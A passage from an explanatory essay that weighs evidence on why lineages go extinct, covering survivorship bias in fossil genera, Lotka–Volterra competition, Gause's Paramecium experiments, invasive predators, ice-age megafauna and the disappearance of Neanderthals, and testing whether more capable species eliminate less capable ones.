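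Some lineages follow the law in stable periods but not during crises. *Dinosaur biodiversity declined well before the asteroid impact* estimates a number that equals 1 if extinction risk is constant and exceeds 1 if it rises with age. The number was 1.08 for dinosaurs across the whole Late Cretaceous, too close to 1 to indicate any effect of age, but 1.48 (95% interval 1.05 to 1.93) in the last ten million years before the impact. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports a similar change in insects around the mass extinction 252 million years ago. Older lineages may have been adapted to conditions that were disappearing.

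Marine genera show the opposite pattern. *Why Are Genus Extinctions Age-Biased in the Marine Fossil Record?* (Finnegan, Payne and Wang, 2007) reports that older genera had lower extinction rates throughout the past 540 million years or so. This could mean that marine lineages improve with age, but it could also be survivorship bias. Suppose there are 100 fragile genera and 100 tough ones, and each crisis kills half of the remaining fragile genera and a tenth of the remaining tough ones. Then 30% of all genera die in the first crisis, 24% of those left die in the second, and 19% in the third. The average risk falls because a smaller share of the surviving genera are fragile, although no genus has become tougher.

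*Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, a preprint by Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), tests this explanation on a large catalogue of marine genera. Their computer model randomly assigns each new genus a fixed toughness. At each of 84 boundaries between geological intervals, it removes as many genera as actually died out, starting with the least tough. The model explained 25% of the variation in survival rates between groups of different ages, but too many old genera survived in it. When the researchers also let each genus's toughness rise or fall temporarily at random at each boundary, the model explained 64%.

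They then let every genus become steadily tougher or weaker with age, and the fit hardly improved. So the pattern in marine genera does not require lineages to get better at surviving. Some lineages may still improve, since gains in some genera could offset losses in others and leave the totals unchanged.

### Bad genes and bad luck

In his 1991 book *Extinction*, the palaeontologist David Raup asked whether species die out because of "bad genes" or "bad luck". A species has bad genes if its traits make it less able to survive than others, and bad luck if, for instance, it lives where an asteroid lands. In that case its traits are irrelevant, and its extinction is no evidence that the survivors were superior.

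In a common case between these two, traits may decide which species survive a disaster even though natural selection never favoured them for that purpose. According to Payne and colleagues, the mass extinction 252 million years ago was worst for sea animals with heavy shells and simple breathing and circulatory systems, probably because the water became warmer, more acidic and poorer in oxygen. At the end of the Cretaceous, animals that scientists consider sensitive to acidic water survived more often than others. The same body could help in one disaster and hurt in another, and no lineage can adapt in advance to an event it has never experienced.

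Raup also studied whether mass extinctions are a separate kind of event or only the largest ordinary extinctions. According to *Forty years later*, a review of the five largest mass extinctions, he could model extinctions of every size with a single process, but he wrote that the fossil record gives "a strong intuitive impression" of two kinds. According to the review, most palaeontologists would agree, because different traits matter in most of the largest extinctions. Statistical models of one crisis may therefore predict another poorly. Reddin, Aberhan and colleagues (2023), in *Oversimplification risks too much*, describe this as the main result of an earlier comparison of three mass extinctions.

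Mass extinctions account for only a small share of the species that have died out, as *Approaches to Macroevolution* points out, so most lineages disappear under ordinary conditions. Chance matters then too, especially once a population is small. In the model by Tikhonov and colleagues, about 57% of extinctions happened to genera that were tough enough to survive but unlucky. But this "luck" includes everything that a single toughness score leaves out. If cooling kills a genus that could have withstood acidic water, the model counts the death as bad luck, whereas Raup might have blamed its genes. So the figure is a poor estimate of how many extinctions happen regardless of traits.

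### When the saying can be tested

"The most adaptable species survives" is circular if survival is the only evidence of adaptability. For example, nautiluses still live in the oceans, while their relatives the ammonites died out around the end of the Cretaceous. Someone could explain this by saying that nautiluses were more adaptable, and cite their survival as the only evidence. But they could have said the same about ammonites if the ammonites had survived instead, so no fossil could count against the explanation.

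The saying becomes informative when researchers first measure or create a difference in adaptability, then see which populations survive. Stelkens, Brockhurst and colleagues (2014) did this in *Hybridization facilitates evolutionary rescue*. They crossed different species of yeast to make hybrids with more genetic variation, then exposed the hybrids and ordinary yeast to increasingly harsh conditions. The hybrids adapted to harsher conditions than crosses within a species did, and survived far more often than their ancestors. The hybrids could have done worse, because crosses between species are often unhealthy.

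Researchers can't experiment on extinct animals, but they can make predictions from traits that the animals had before a disaster. *Identifying the most surprising victims of mass extinction events*, by Finnegan, Rasmussen and Harper (2017), uses ordinary intervals to estimate how much risk each brachiopod should have faced in the Late Ordovician mass extinction. Victims with a low estimated risk need further explanation. Even past survival can be a fair measure of toughness if researchers use it to predict a later event, because the prediction can fail and so isn't circular. Tikhonov and colleagues did this and found two fairly mild extinctions, about 282 and 245 million years ago, that removed surprisingly many old genera.

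A successful prediction also has to concern the trait Megginson was talking about, the ability to adjust. Wide range has the strongest support as a protection in ordinary times, but a widespread genus may survive a change without adjusting to it, because the change does not reach everywhere it lives. The yeast experiment tests the ability to adjust more directly than the fossil evidence on range does, though only for small organisms over a short time.

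## When one species eliminates another

The outcome of competition between two species is a separate question from what helps a lineage last. In the simplest ecological theory, that outcome depends on how large one species' advantage is and on niche overlap, the degree to which the two need the same resources in the same places.

### The mathematics of competition

Consider a species living alone. N₁ is the number of individuals and K₁ is the carrying capacity, the largest number that its surroundings can support. When the species is rare, it grows at a rate of r₁ per individual, and growth slows as the population approaches K₁:

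dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − N₁/K₁).

The left side is the speed at which the population changes, which falls to zero when N₁ equals K₁.

Now a second species arrives and eats some of the same food. Suppose that each newcomer uses up as much of what species 1 needs as a members of species 1 would. If a is 1, a newcomer is as great a burden as one more member of species 1. If a is 0.2, it takes five newcomers to have that effect. The equation becomes

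dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + aN₂)/K₁),

and its counterpart for the second species is

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + bN₁)/K₂),

where b is the effect of one member of species 1 on species 2. Ecologists call these the competitive Lotka–Volterra equations, after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra.

We can predict the outcome by checking whether a few individuals of each species could increase in number when the other species is at its carrying capacity. If species 2 is at K₂ and species 1 is very rare, the bracket in the first equation is about 1 − aK₂/K₁, so species 1 increases if K₁ > aK₂. By the same reasoning, if K₂ < bK₁, a small population of species 2 shrinks when species 1 is at K₁. When both conditions hold, species 1 eliminates species 2, which is called competitive exclusion.

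If K₁ > aK₂ but K₂ > bK₁, either species can recover when it is rare, so both persist. Setting both growth rates to zero gives their final numbers:

N₁ = (K₁ − aK₂)/(1 − ab) and N₂ = (K₂ − bK₁)/(1 − ab).

Three examples show how overlap and advantage combine.

| K₁ | K₂ | a and b | Final number of species 1 | Final number of species 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.8 | about 778 | about 278 |
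| 1,000 | 300 | 0.2 | about 979 | about 104 |

In the first example, the two species need exactly the same resources, and a small advantage is enough for species 1 to eliminate species 2. In the second, species 1 has the same advantage, but species 2 survives because it has some resources to itself. In the third, species 1 has more than three times the carrying capacity of species 2 and still doesn't eliminate it.

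When a and b are equal, the weaker species survives as long as b is less than K₂/K₁, so its survival depends as much on the overlap between the species as on their difference in carrying capacity. A species with 90% of its rival's carrying capacity can survive any overlap below 0.9, while one with 30% can survive only if the overlap is below 0.3.

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in these conditions. Breeding faster brings a species to its final number sooner but doesn't determine whether its rival survives. Exclusion can take a long time. In the first example, species 2 shrinks at a rate of r₂/9 once it is rare, so if r₂ is 0.5 a year, its numbers halve about every 12 years.

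If K₁ < aK₂ and K₂ < bK₁, neither species can invade when the other is established, so the one with the head start usually wins. Its win is therefore not evidence that it is the better competitor.

The model keeps a, b and both carrying capacities fixed, although animals change their diets and the weather changes the food supply. It also omits predators and chance events, so the 104 survivors in the third example are safe from a terrible winter that might kill them all in reality.

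The model's most important limitation is that the two species affect each other only by using up what both need. They can't eat each other, infect each other or destroy each other's habitat. A species that clears forests, for example, lowers the carrying capacity for the animals that live there. If K₂ in the third example fell from 300 to below 200, species 2 would die out even if the overlap stayed the same.

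### Gause's test tubes

The Russian biologist Georgy Gause tested these ideas on single-celled animals. In *The Struggle for Existence*, Gause (1934) wrote that people had discussed this struggle at length in the nineteenth century but had scarcely tried to find out what it was.

Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence* summarises an experiment in which Gause grew three species of *Paramecium* in tubes containing bacteria and yeast. Each species reached a stable population when grown alone. *Paramecium caudatum* died out when it shared a tube with *P. aurelia* but survived alongside *P. bursaria*. Like *P. caudatum*, *P. aurelia* lived mostly on bacteria suspended in the liquid, whereas *P. bursaria* ate mostly yeast. The survival of *P. caudatum* therefore depended on whether its neighbour ate the same food.

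Conditions also affected which species was the better competitor, so no single ranking of the two would predict the winner in every tube. In *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia*, but that *P. aurelia* better withstood the waste products that built up in the tube. *P. caudatum* therefore had the advantage when success depended on using food quickly, and *P. aurelia* when it depended on tolerating waste.

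Biologists often call competitive exclusion Gause's law, although he never stated it as a law. His experiments show that exclusion can happen, but he ran them in test tubes, which had few places to hide and no predators to keep the stronger competitor's numbers down.

### Clams and brachiopods

Over millions of years, one group of animals often declines as a similar group spreads. *The role of species competition in biodiversity* (Packham, 2015) describes two ways this could happen. In active displacement, the rising group causes the decline by taking resources that both need. In passive replacement, the established group prevents its competitor from spreading, and the competitor spreads only when the established group declines for some other reason. The best-known example of passive replacement is the spread of mammals after most dinosaurs died out.

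Clams and brachiopods were long the standard example of active displacement. Many species of both live in similar places and filter food from the water. Brachiopods were more diverse before the mass extinction of 252 million years ago and clams were more diverse afterwards, so many palaeontologists thought clams had gradually displaced brachiopods by being better built.

Gould and Calloway, in *Clams and brachiopods*, counted the genera in each group and found no gradual replacement. The mass extinction had hit brachiopods hard and clams relatively lightly. In the periods before and after it, the two groups tended to gain and lose genera together. If clams had been driving out brachiopods, brachiopod genera should have declined as clam genera increased. Gould and Calloway described the groups as "ships that pass in the night", though they warned that part of the correlation might come from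 differences in how much rock survives from each period.

Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023) tested this again in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*, using fossils of 2,484 genera of bivalves (clams and their relatives) and 3,427 genera of brachiopods. They estimated how fast new genera appeared and existing ones went extinct in each group. If bivalves had suppressed brachiopods, new brachiopod genera should have appeared more slowly when there were many bivalve genera.

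Guo and colleagues found no sign that bivalves held brachiopods back in intervals without a mass extinction. New brachiopod genera did appear more slowly when there were more bivalve genera, but so did new bivalve genera, so the slowdown isn't good evidence that bivalves were outcompeting brachiopods. Both groups produced new genera rapidly after mass extinctions, when few genera of either were left, and this was enough to create the correlation. The brachiopod orders that survived the end-Permian extinction had recovered their earlier diversity by the Middle to Late Jurassic, although bivalves were plentiful.

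The bivalves' advantage seems to have been physiological. The seas became extremely hot after the extinction. Bivalves diversified immediately, whereas brachiopods took about two million years longer and diversified mainly after the water had cooled. A group can therefore become far more diverse than a similar one because it tolerated a disaster better, without taking anything from the other.

Brachiopods and bivalves do compete in some places. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment in which mussels caged with brachiopods raised the brachiopods' death rate, especially when predators were absent. But predators and other disturbances usually prevent one species from eliminating another in the sea, and brachiopods still outnumber bivalves in some regions.

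### How often competition could explain a replacement

Clams and brachiopods are only one case, so Michael Benton and Glenn Storrs looked at all the families of tetrapods, the group that includes amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. They sorted the families by body size, diet, habitat and region. In *Replacement events among tetrapods*, they argued that a new family could have displaced an older one only if the two shared a category and either overlapped in time or followed closely on each other.

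Only about 5% of cases met this minimum requirement. In one of them, rodents replaced the multituberculates, an extinct group of rodent-like mammals. Most new families seem instead to have taken up ways of life that no other family was using at the time.

The 5% figure is the share of cases that competition could explain, so the share it did explain may be smaller. On the other hand, the study counted families, so it would miss one species of fox eliminating another, since both belong to the same family. Benton and Storrs's result is therefore better evidence about the origin of major groups than about the fate of individual species.

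### Dogs and cats in North America

The strongest fossil case for active displacement comes from the dog family, which has lost two of its three subfamilies. In *The role of clade competition in the diversification of North American canids*, Silvestro and colleagues (2015) tested competition, changes in climate, and the evolution of larger bodies as possible causes. They used about 1,500 fossil finds from 120 dog-family species and 744 finds from 115 species in five other carnivore families, including cats and bears.

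According to *Competition for resources caused extinction of canid lineages* (Alisson, 2015), canids of the subfamily Borophaginae were at first smaller than those of the subfamily Hesperocyoninae, but gradually evolved larger bodies and so became more similar to them. Extinction rates among the Hesperocyoninae rose between 20 and 10 million years ago. Cats arrived from Eurasia about 20 million years ago and may have helped drive the Hesperocyoninae to extinction. The Borophaginae, which had 30 to 40 species, then declined as cats diversified and disappeared about 4 million years ago.

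Silvestro and colleagues concluded that competition had mattered more than climate or body size. It raised the rate at which species died out and reduced the rate at which new ones appeared. A subfamily can disappear because of the reduced rate of new species even if its existing species last as long as before, since every species eventually dies out and nothing replaces it.

The third subfamily, the Caninae, contains all living dogs, wolves and foxes. Cats seem to have had no effect on it. Tiago Quental, one of the researchers, told Alisson that Caninae species also died out regularly but that new ones replaced them. The researchers suspect that the Caninae survived because they lived differently from cats and from the other two subfamilies, as the Lotka–Volterra equations would predict.

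But this evidence is a correlation between the number of species in one group and the fate of another. Cats could have diversified as dogs declined because some unmeasured change in the landscape or the prey suited cats better. Two species on the same continent may also never meet, or may eat different animals.

Graciotti, Quental and Gonçalves Neto (2025) have since measured competition more directly in *Ecological and spatial overlap indicate interspecific competition during North American canid radiation*. They estimated which species of the dog family lived at the same time and in the same places, and used body mass and measurements of skulls and teeth to estimate how similar their ways of life were. They report that competition slowed the appearance of new species early in the family's history, but they found no link between the intensity of competition and the rate of extinction.

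This weakens the claim that one group of dogs eliminated another, but it does not directly test the claim about cats, since the new measures cover only the dog family. Even if cats did drive out the Borophaginae, the researchers' proposed reason is that cats were more efficient predators, and nobody has shown that intelligence made them so.

### Introduced predators

Extinctions since 1500 are much easier to study, because people have often recorded which animals arrived and which disappeared. *Invasive predators and global biodiversity loss* (Doherty, Glen and colleagues, 2016) linked mammals that people had introduced to new places with the extinction of 87 species of birds, 45 of mammals and 10 of reptiles, together 58% of all recent extinctions in the three groups. Only 30 species of predator were involved in these extinctions, and they also helped endanger several hundred other species.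 Rodents contributed to 75 extinctions and cats to 63, according to Deakin University's *Invasive predators major cause of extinctions*, with some extinct species counted under both.

Islands make up 5.3% of the world's land but account for 75% of the known extinctions of birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles since 1500, according to *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates*. Hawaii and New Zealand had no native land mammals that hunted birds on the ground, so many of their birds nested there and had no defence against rats or cats. The Conversation's *Invasive predators are eating the world's animals to extinction* reports that introduced predators threaten comparatively few species on continents other than Australia. Most continental animals evolved among similar predators.

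The brown tree snake is the best-known example of a single predator eliminating many species. It reached the Pacific island of Guam around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions* lists it with rats and cats among the worst predators of birds. Some of the species the snake eliminated on Guam survived on other islands or in captivity, so not every loss was a global extinction.

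A predator can eliminate its prey more easily than a competitor can eliminate its rival. The snakes ate lizards and rodents as well as birds, so they remained numerous as the birds became scarce and kept taking the few birds they found. If they had eaten only birds, they would have starved, which might have given the last birds a chance to recover.

Diseases can work in the same way when they infect several species. The chytrid fungus, which people have spread through the trade in live amphibians, attacks the skin of frogs and salamanders. Some species carry it without becoming very ill, so it can persist in a pond after a more vulnerable species has died out there. Many biologists blame it for the decline of hundreds of amphibian species, and think some of these are now extinct.

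Extinction can also result when one introduced species helps another. In Hawaii, introduced pigs damage the forest in ways that help introduced mosquitoes spread, and the mosquitoes carry malaria and pox to native birds, according to *Global Patterns and Drivers of Avian Extinctions*.

### How good is the evidence against foxes and cats?

Biologists have usually judged the cause of these extinctions case by case, and some now doubt those judgments. Wallach and Lundgren (2025), in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, examined the extinctions and declines of Australian mammals that biologists blame on these two predators. For 43.6% of the lost populations attributed to foxes and 19.6% of those attributed to cats, the records could not confirm that the animals had disappeared after the predator arrived.

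Wallach and Lundgren then looked for studies that had measured both predators and prey. They found none for about three-quarters of the species said to be threatened by foxes, and four-fifths of those said to be threatened by cats. In the available studies, threatened mammals were scarcer in places with more foxes, but their numbers did not reliably fall when foxes increased. Cat numbers did not correlate with the numbers of threatened mammals, either across places or over time. Wallach and Lundgren also note that other researchers have criticised the claims about chytrid fungus for relying too much on expert opinion.

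Predators may have eliminated a population even where there is no evidence that they did. A population last recorded before foxes arrived may have survived unrecorded until the foxes came. Surveys of surviving populations may also underestimate the predators' effect, because the most vulnerable populations are already gone.

In January 2026, twenty-six researchers, including Woinarski, Legge and Doherty, replied in *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe* that controlling introduced predators remains essential for conserving Australia's mammals.

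Islands provide better evidence than expert opinion, because people have tried removing the invaders. *Globally important islands where eradicating invasive mammals will benefit highly threatened vertebrates* reports more than 1,200 attempts to eradicate introduced mammals, about 85% of them successful, and clear recoveries of native species afterwards. If something else had been killing the native species, removing the mammals would not have helped.

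### Extinction through competition alone

Introduced animals have driven birds to extinction mainly by preying on them. Extinctions through competition alone are much harder to find, even though people have moved thousands of species into the ranges of possible rivals. New Zealand, for example, now has roughly as many foreign plant species growing wild as native ones, but only a few of its native plants have died out.

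More native plants may disappear, since exclusion can be slow, but there are good reasons to expect many to coexist with the new plants. The new plant may do best in wet soil and the native one in dry soil, or insects may attack whichever is more common. A native plant can then lose most of its range without disappearing, like species 2 in the third example above.

### Is there a nonhuman example?

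The Noema essay accepts that humans have caused the extinction of less intelligent species but names no other species that has done so. Rats and cats seem to have done so too. Mammals generally have much larger brains than reptiles of the same size, and introduced mammals contributed to ten reptile extinctions, in many cases by preying on the reptiles.

People carried these predators to the islands and often cleared the forests. One could therefore attribute these extinctions to humans, which is reasonable if the question is who bears responsibility. But the birds still died because rats that had arrived by ship hunted them.

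These cases are also weak evidence for the capability argument because rats and cats succeeded against animals that had never evolved defences against them, and cleverness may have contributed little. The brown tree snake eliminated animals on Guam that were almost certainly more intelligent than itself. One was the Mariana crow, which belongs to one of the cleverest families of birds and now survives in the wild only on the nearby island of Rota. The crow's advantage in intelligence over the snake was far smaller than that of humans over gorillas, but its loss shows that a more intelligent animal can lose to a less intelligent one that finds its nest at night.

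Cases without human help are rarer and less certain. Cats reached North America by themselves, so if they did eliminate a subfamily of dogs, they are one example. Another possible example is the extinction of the sparassodonts, relatives of marsupials that were once South America's top mammalian predators and included a sabre-toothed form. They died out after carnivores related to cats and dogs arrived from the north, and many researchers blamed competition. *No evidence for niche competition* tested this explanation for the South American sabre-tooth and found no support for it.

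A species other than humans can therefore eliminate another, though in most well-documented cases humans brought the two together. No case without humans clearly shows that one species eliminated another because it was more intelligent.

### Plants and the Devonian seas

The essay's other main example is the Late Devonian, when plants may have helped cause a mass extinction. Early land plants were small and shallow-rooted, but by about 385 million years ago some had become trees with deep roots. In the proposed mechanism, these roots broke up rock and formed soil, and rain washed phosphorus and other nutrients into rivers and the sea, where they fertilised algae. Bacteria that decomposed the dead algae then used up oxygen in the water. Plants also removed carbon dioxide from the air, which may have cooled the climate.

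Several observations fit this account. The extinctions were worst in warm, shallow seas, where reefs collapsed. Many rocks of the period are black shales, which form when dead matter collects in water with little oxygen. Fertiliser running off farmland into the sea causes the same process on a small scale today.

The timing is less convincing because forests spread over millions of years, while the extinctions came in pulses, the two largest about 372 and 359 million years ago. A gradual process can cause sudden damage if it crosses a threshold, but something else may have set off each crisis, such as volcanic eruptions, which could also have changed the climate and added nutrients to the sea.

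Plants are therefore a plausible contributor to the extinctions, and the essay's cautious wording is justified. Most of the species that died out lived in the sea and did not compete with trees. If the account is correct, it shows that one group can lower another's carrying capacity without competing with it, an effect the Lotka–Volterra equations leave out.

### The large animals of the last ice age

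The loss of large land animals over roughly the last 50,000 years is the largest set of extinctions that people may have caused. Its value as evidence depends on how much of the loss was due to people rather than the changing climate.

Climate alone is a poor explanation. Large animals had survived earlier changes in climate, and the losses came at different times in different places, although a worldwide change might be expected to cause them all at once. Australia lost most of its large animals tens of thousands of years before the Americas did. In both places the losses came after people arrived, but how long after is uncertain.

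Islands help to separate the effects of human arrival from those of the end of the ice age. Woolly mammoths disappeared from mainland Siberia around the end of the ice age, about 10,000 years ago, but survived on Wrangel Island in the Arctic until about 4,000 years ago. Ground sloths also survived on Caribbean islands for thousands of years after they died out on the American mainland. The end of the ice age affected these islands too, but people reached them much later.

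New Zealand is the clearest case. People settled there around 1300, when the climate was fairly stable, and within about two centuries all nine species of moa were extinct. Moa were flightless birds, and the largest weighed over 200 kilograms. Archaeologists have found large numbers of moa bones at butchering sites.

People could have had this effect without killing many animals each year. If deaths exceed births by 3% of the population each year, a population of one million falls below 1,000 in about 230 years. Like the snakes on Guam, human hunters could eat other things when their favourite prey became scarce, so they could keep hunting it.

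### Why Africa lost fewer

Africa lost about 20% of its genera of large mammals, while the Americas lost more than 70% and Australia nearly 90%. The usual explanation is that African animals had evolved alongside human hunters, whereas animals elsewhere met them suddenly, as the birds of Guam met the snake.

Africa's smaller losses may have other explanations. Tropical diseases may have kept human populations there small. Africa may also have lost its most vulnerable species long before, as the decline of East African carnivores over the past four million years suggests. And because the ice age changed conditions less in much of Africa than in the north, smaller losses there would also fit the climate explanation. Africa's record is consistent with human responsibility, but it can't rule out climate on its own.

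### Disputes that remain

Researchers still disagree about how much people contributed to the extinctions, and by what means. In Australia, archaeologists have found no undisputed site where people killed the large animals that died out, and it is uncertain when the last of these animals died. The lack of undisputed kill sites is limited evidence against hunting, since bones that old seldom survive and a few centuries of hunting would leave few traces. Fires that people lit may have done more damage than hunting.

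People in North America hunted mammoths about 13,000 years ago, but there is little direct evidence that they hunted most of the other large animals that disappeared. The climate was also changing abruptly at the time, so the effects of hunting and climate are hard to separate. The changing climate may have weakened populations that hunters then wiped out.

The date of human arrival is also in dispute. Researchers have dated footprints at White Sands, New Mexico, to between 21,000 and 23,000 years ago, and radiocarbon dates published in 2025 supported that age, though some archaeologists remain doubtful. If the date is right, people and large animals shared the continent for about 10,000 years before most of the extinctions. In that case, people's arrival alone would not explain the losses, and a later change in their numbers, their weapons or the climate must have helped cause them.

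## What is known about Neanderthals and their disappearance

Neanderthals were close relatives of modern humans (*Homo sapiens*) and disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans spreading through Europe. Their case supports the capability argument only if they were less intelligent than modern humans and disappeared partly for that reason.

### Dates and overlap

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 years ago until about 40,000 years ago, according to Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*. They lasted about 390,000 years, longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed, although the starting date depends on which early fossils researchers count as Neanderthals.

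The date of their disappearance is uncertain because it is close to the limit of radiocarbon dating. Half the radioactive carbon in a bone decays every 5,730 years, so a 45,000-year-old bone has only about 0.4% of it left. If recent carbon from varnish or soil makes up just 1% of the carbon in a sample, the bone will seem about 35,000 years old.

Fotiadou, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, describe a Neanderthal bone from Goyet, a cave in Belgium, that was probably dated too young. The bone was dated to 37,000 to 36,000 years ago, but its mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers, was identical to that of a Neanderthal from the same cave who lived 43,000 to 42,000 years ago. Varnish had probably contaminated the bone.

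Modern humans reached Europe more than 45,000 years ago and overlapped with Neanderthals there for at least 5,000 years, according to Sümer, Rougier and colleagues (2024), in *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*. A few arrived earlier and stayed for a time at Grotte Mandrin, a rock shelter in southern France, about 54,000 years ago, according to Slimak, Vimala and colleagues (2024), in *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction*. But two groups can share a continent for thousands of years and rarely meet, and in Belgium the ages of bone tools suggest that Neanderthals were gone before modern humans arrived.

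### Strength and energy needs

Neanderthals were shorter and heavier than most modern humans. Men were about 165 centimetres tall and probably weighed 75 to 80 kilograms. Neanderthals had broad chests, thick limb bones and large areas on their bones where muscles attached. Researchers can measure these features but have to infer strength from them, because muscle doesn't fossilise.

Researchers also infer that Neanderthals needed more food than modern humans. Estimates of the difference range from about a hundred to several hundred kilocalories a day, depending on assumptions about climate, clothing and activity. If each Neanderthal needed 10% more food, the same hunting ground would support about 9% fewer Neanderthals than modern humans. That would be enough for competitive exclusion if both groups lived on exactly the same resources. Neanderthals' strong bodies helped them kill large animals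 at close range but may have been a handicap when food was scarce.

### Brains and the TKTL1 gene

Neanderthal brains were about as large as those of modern humans living at the same time, and slightly larger than the average today. The inside of a Neanderthal skull is longer and lower than that of a living person, which is rounder and has more space for the cerebellum at the back and the parietal lobes at the top. These parts of the brain contribute to planning, attention and tool use, among many other things, but nobody knows how a rounder brain changed people's abilities.

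Researchers disagree about whether a change in a gene called TKTL1 gave modern humans more neurons than Neanderthals. The version in almost all living people differs from the Neanderthal version in a single building block of the resulting protein. In 2022 Anneline Pinson, Wieland Huttner and colleagues put each version into the brains of mouse embryos. Only the modern version increased the number of a type of stem cell that produces neurons. Human brain tissue grown in the laboratory also produced fewer of these cells when the researchers gave it the Neanderthal version. They inferred that modern humans developed more neurons in the front of the brain than Neanderthals did.

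Roberto Herai and colleagues objected in 2023 that a small number of living people carry the Neanderthal version of the gene, with no known effect on their abilities. Pinson and colleagues replied that they had shown an effect on developing tissue, and that its consequences for the adult brain were a separate question. The experiments therefore do not show that Neanderthals were less intelligent. Many genes influence brain growth, and others could compensate for this one.

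### Tools, fire and symbols

Archaeologists can study intelligence more directly through what Neanderthals made. They shaped blocks of stone so that they could strike off flakes of a planned shape, and they used tar from birch bark as glue. Neanderthals, or their immediate ancestors, also learned early to make fire. In 2025 Rob Davis, Nick Ashton and colleagues reported burnt soil, cracked flint tools and two pieces of pyrite from Barnham in England, all more than 400,000 years old. Pyrite gives off sparks when struck with flint, and it is rare in the area, so people probably brought it there. The site has no human bones, so the researchers infer from fossils elsewhere that early Neanderthals lived there.

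The evidence that Neanderthals used symbols is thinner. About 176,000 years ago, they broke off stalagmites and arranged them in rings deep inside Bruniquel Cave in France. Elsewhere they collected eagle talons and coloured minerals. Some researchers credit them with cave paintings in Spain that seem to be more than 64,000 years old, but others dispute the dates. Modern humans left far more ornaments and images in Europe, including carved figures, though most of these date from about the time Neanderthals disappeared or later. About 100,000 years ago, modern humans in what is now Israel made stone tools very similar to those of Neanderthals in the same region, so the later difference may be due more to accumulated culture than to differences in their brains.

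Researchers also often can't tell who made a particular object. The Châtelperronian, a style of toolmaking found with some ornaments in France and northern Spain, was long the best evidence that late Neanderthals made complex objects. Slimak and colleagues now attribute it to modern humans, citing similar tools from Lebanon and a modern human hip bone from a Châtelperronian layer in Burgundy. At Ranis in Germany, DNA from bone fragments showed that modern humans had made another disputed style of tools. If researchers assign every advanced style to modern humans because it is advanced, comparing the two groups' abilities becomes circular, so bones and DNA are better evidence of who made the tools.

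### Diet, climate and social networks

Nitrogen in Neanderthal bones indicates that they got most of their protein from meat. Plants contain less protein, so this method reveals little about them, but remains in hardened dental plaque show that Neanderthals ate plants too. Some coastal groups also collected shellfish. At Neumark-Nord in Germany, about 125,000 years ago, Neanderthals smashed the bones of at least 172 large animals, apparently to boil out the grease. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* (Ríos, Kivell and colleagues, 2019) mentions their flexible diet among the findings that make it harder to argue that modern humans simply outcompeted Neanderthals.

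Neanderthals lived through warm periods with forests and cold ones with open steppe, but their range shrank when the climate was harsh. Fotiadou and colleagues combined the locations of archaeological sites with reconstructions of past climate. They estimate that the area suitable for Neanderthals declined after the last warm period, about 125,000 years ago, and reached a low about 65,000 years ago. Modern humans also coped with cold, including those at Ranis, who lived on a cold steppe although their ancestors had left Africa only recently.

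The clearest apparent difference in adaptability is social. People with contacts over a wide area can learn new techniques, find partners and get help when local food runs out. Slimak and colleagues see similar toolmaking styles on both sides of the Mediterranean as evidence that early modern humans in Europe had such wide contacts. They believe Neanderthals' networks were much narrower. But similar tools are only indirect evidence of contact. DNA is a better test, at least of whether groups exchanged partners.

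### How few Neanderthals there were

Everyone inherits two copies of most of their DNA, one from each parent. In a population of constant size, the share of positions at which the two copies differ settles at about

H = 4Nμ,

where μ is the chance of a mutation at a given position in each generation. N is the effective population size, which is the number of breeding individuals in an idealised population with the same amount of variation. It is usually smaller than the actual number of people.

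The Goyet Neanderthal that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied in most detail had about 1.5 differences per 10,000 positions. Early modern humans had 6 to 8, according to *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* (Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues, 2026). If the mutation rate is 1.25 per 100 million positions per generation, 1.5 differences imply an effective population of 3,000, and 7.5 imply 15,000. Ríos and colleagues also give about 3,000 as the average estimate for Neanderthals. In 2024 Liming Li, Joshua Akey and colleagues lowered their own estimate from about 3,400 to 2,400, because some of the variation in Neanderthal genomes had come from modern humans.

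These figures are averages over a very long time, so they don't show how many Neanderthals were alive when modern humans arrived. A population that was once very small can also have little genetic variation long after its numbers recover.

### Inbreeding in Spain and Siberia

Small groups often have to find partners among relatives. At El Sidrón in Spain, 13 Neanderthals who lived about 49,000 years ago belonged to a closely related group. Ríos and colleagues examined 1,674 of their bones and teeth and identified 17 anomalies that they think were present from birth. Four of the 13 had a gap in the top vertebra of the neck. Among living people, about 0.1% have a gap at the front of this bone, and 0.7% to 3.8% have one at the back.

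Ríos and colleagues suggest that this inbreeding may have been an early sign of the Neanderthals' collapse. But relatives can inherit the same anomaly from one ancestor, so the four cases are not independent. In living people, these gaps rarely cause symptoms. The bones are good evidence of inbreeding, but much weaker evidence that it reduced the group's chances of survival.

Neanderthals in the Altai Mountains of Siberia were more inbred than early modern humans and a later Neanderthal from Vindija in Croatia. One Altai woman, who lived about 120,000 years ago, had parents as closely related as half-siblings. Massilani and colleagues estimate that 20% of her genome consists of long stretches in which both copies are the same because her parents shared recent ancestors. The figure was 24% for a man from the same cave, 14% for the Vindija Neanderthal and 1% to 6% for early modern humans. They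 infer that the Altai Neanderthals lived in populations of fewer than 50, and the Vindija Neanderthal in a larger one.

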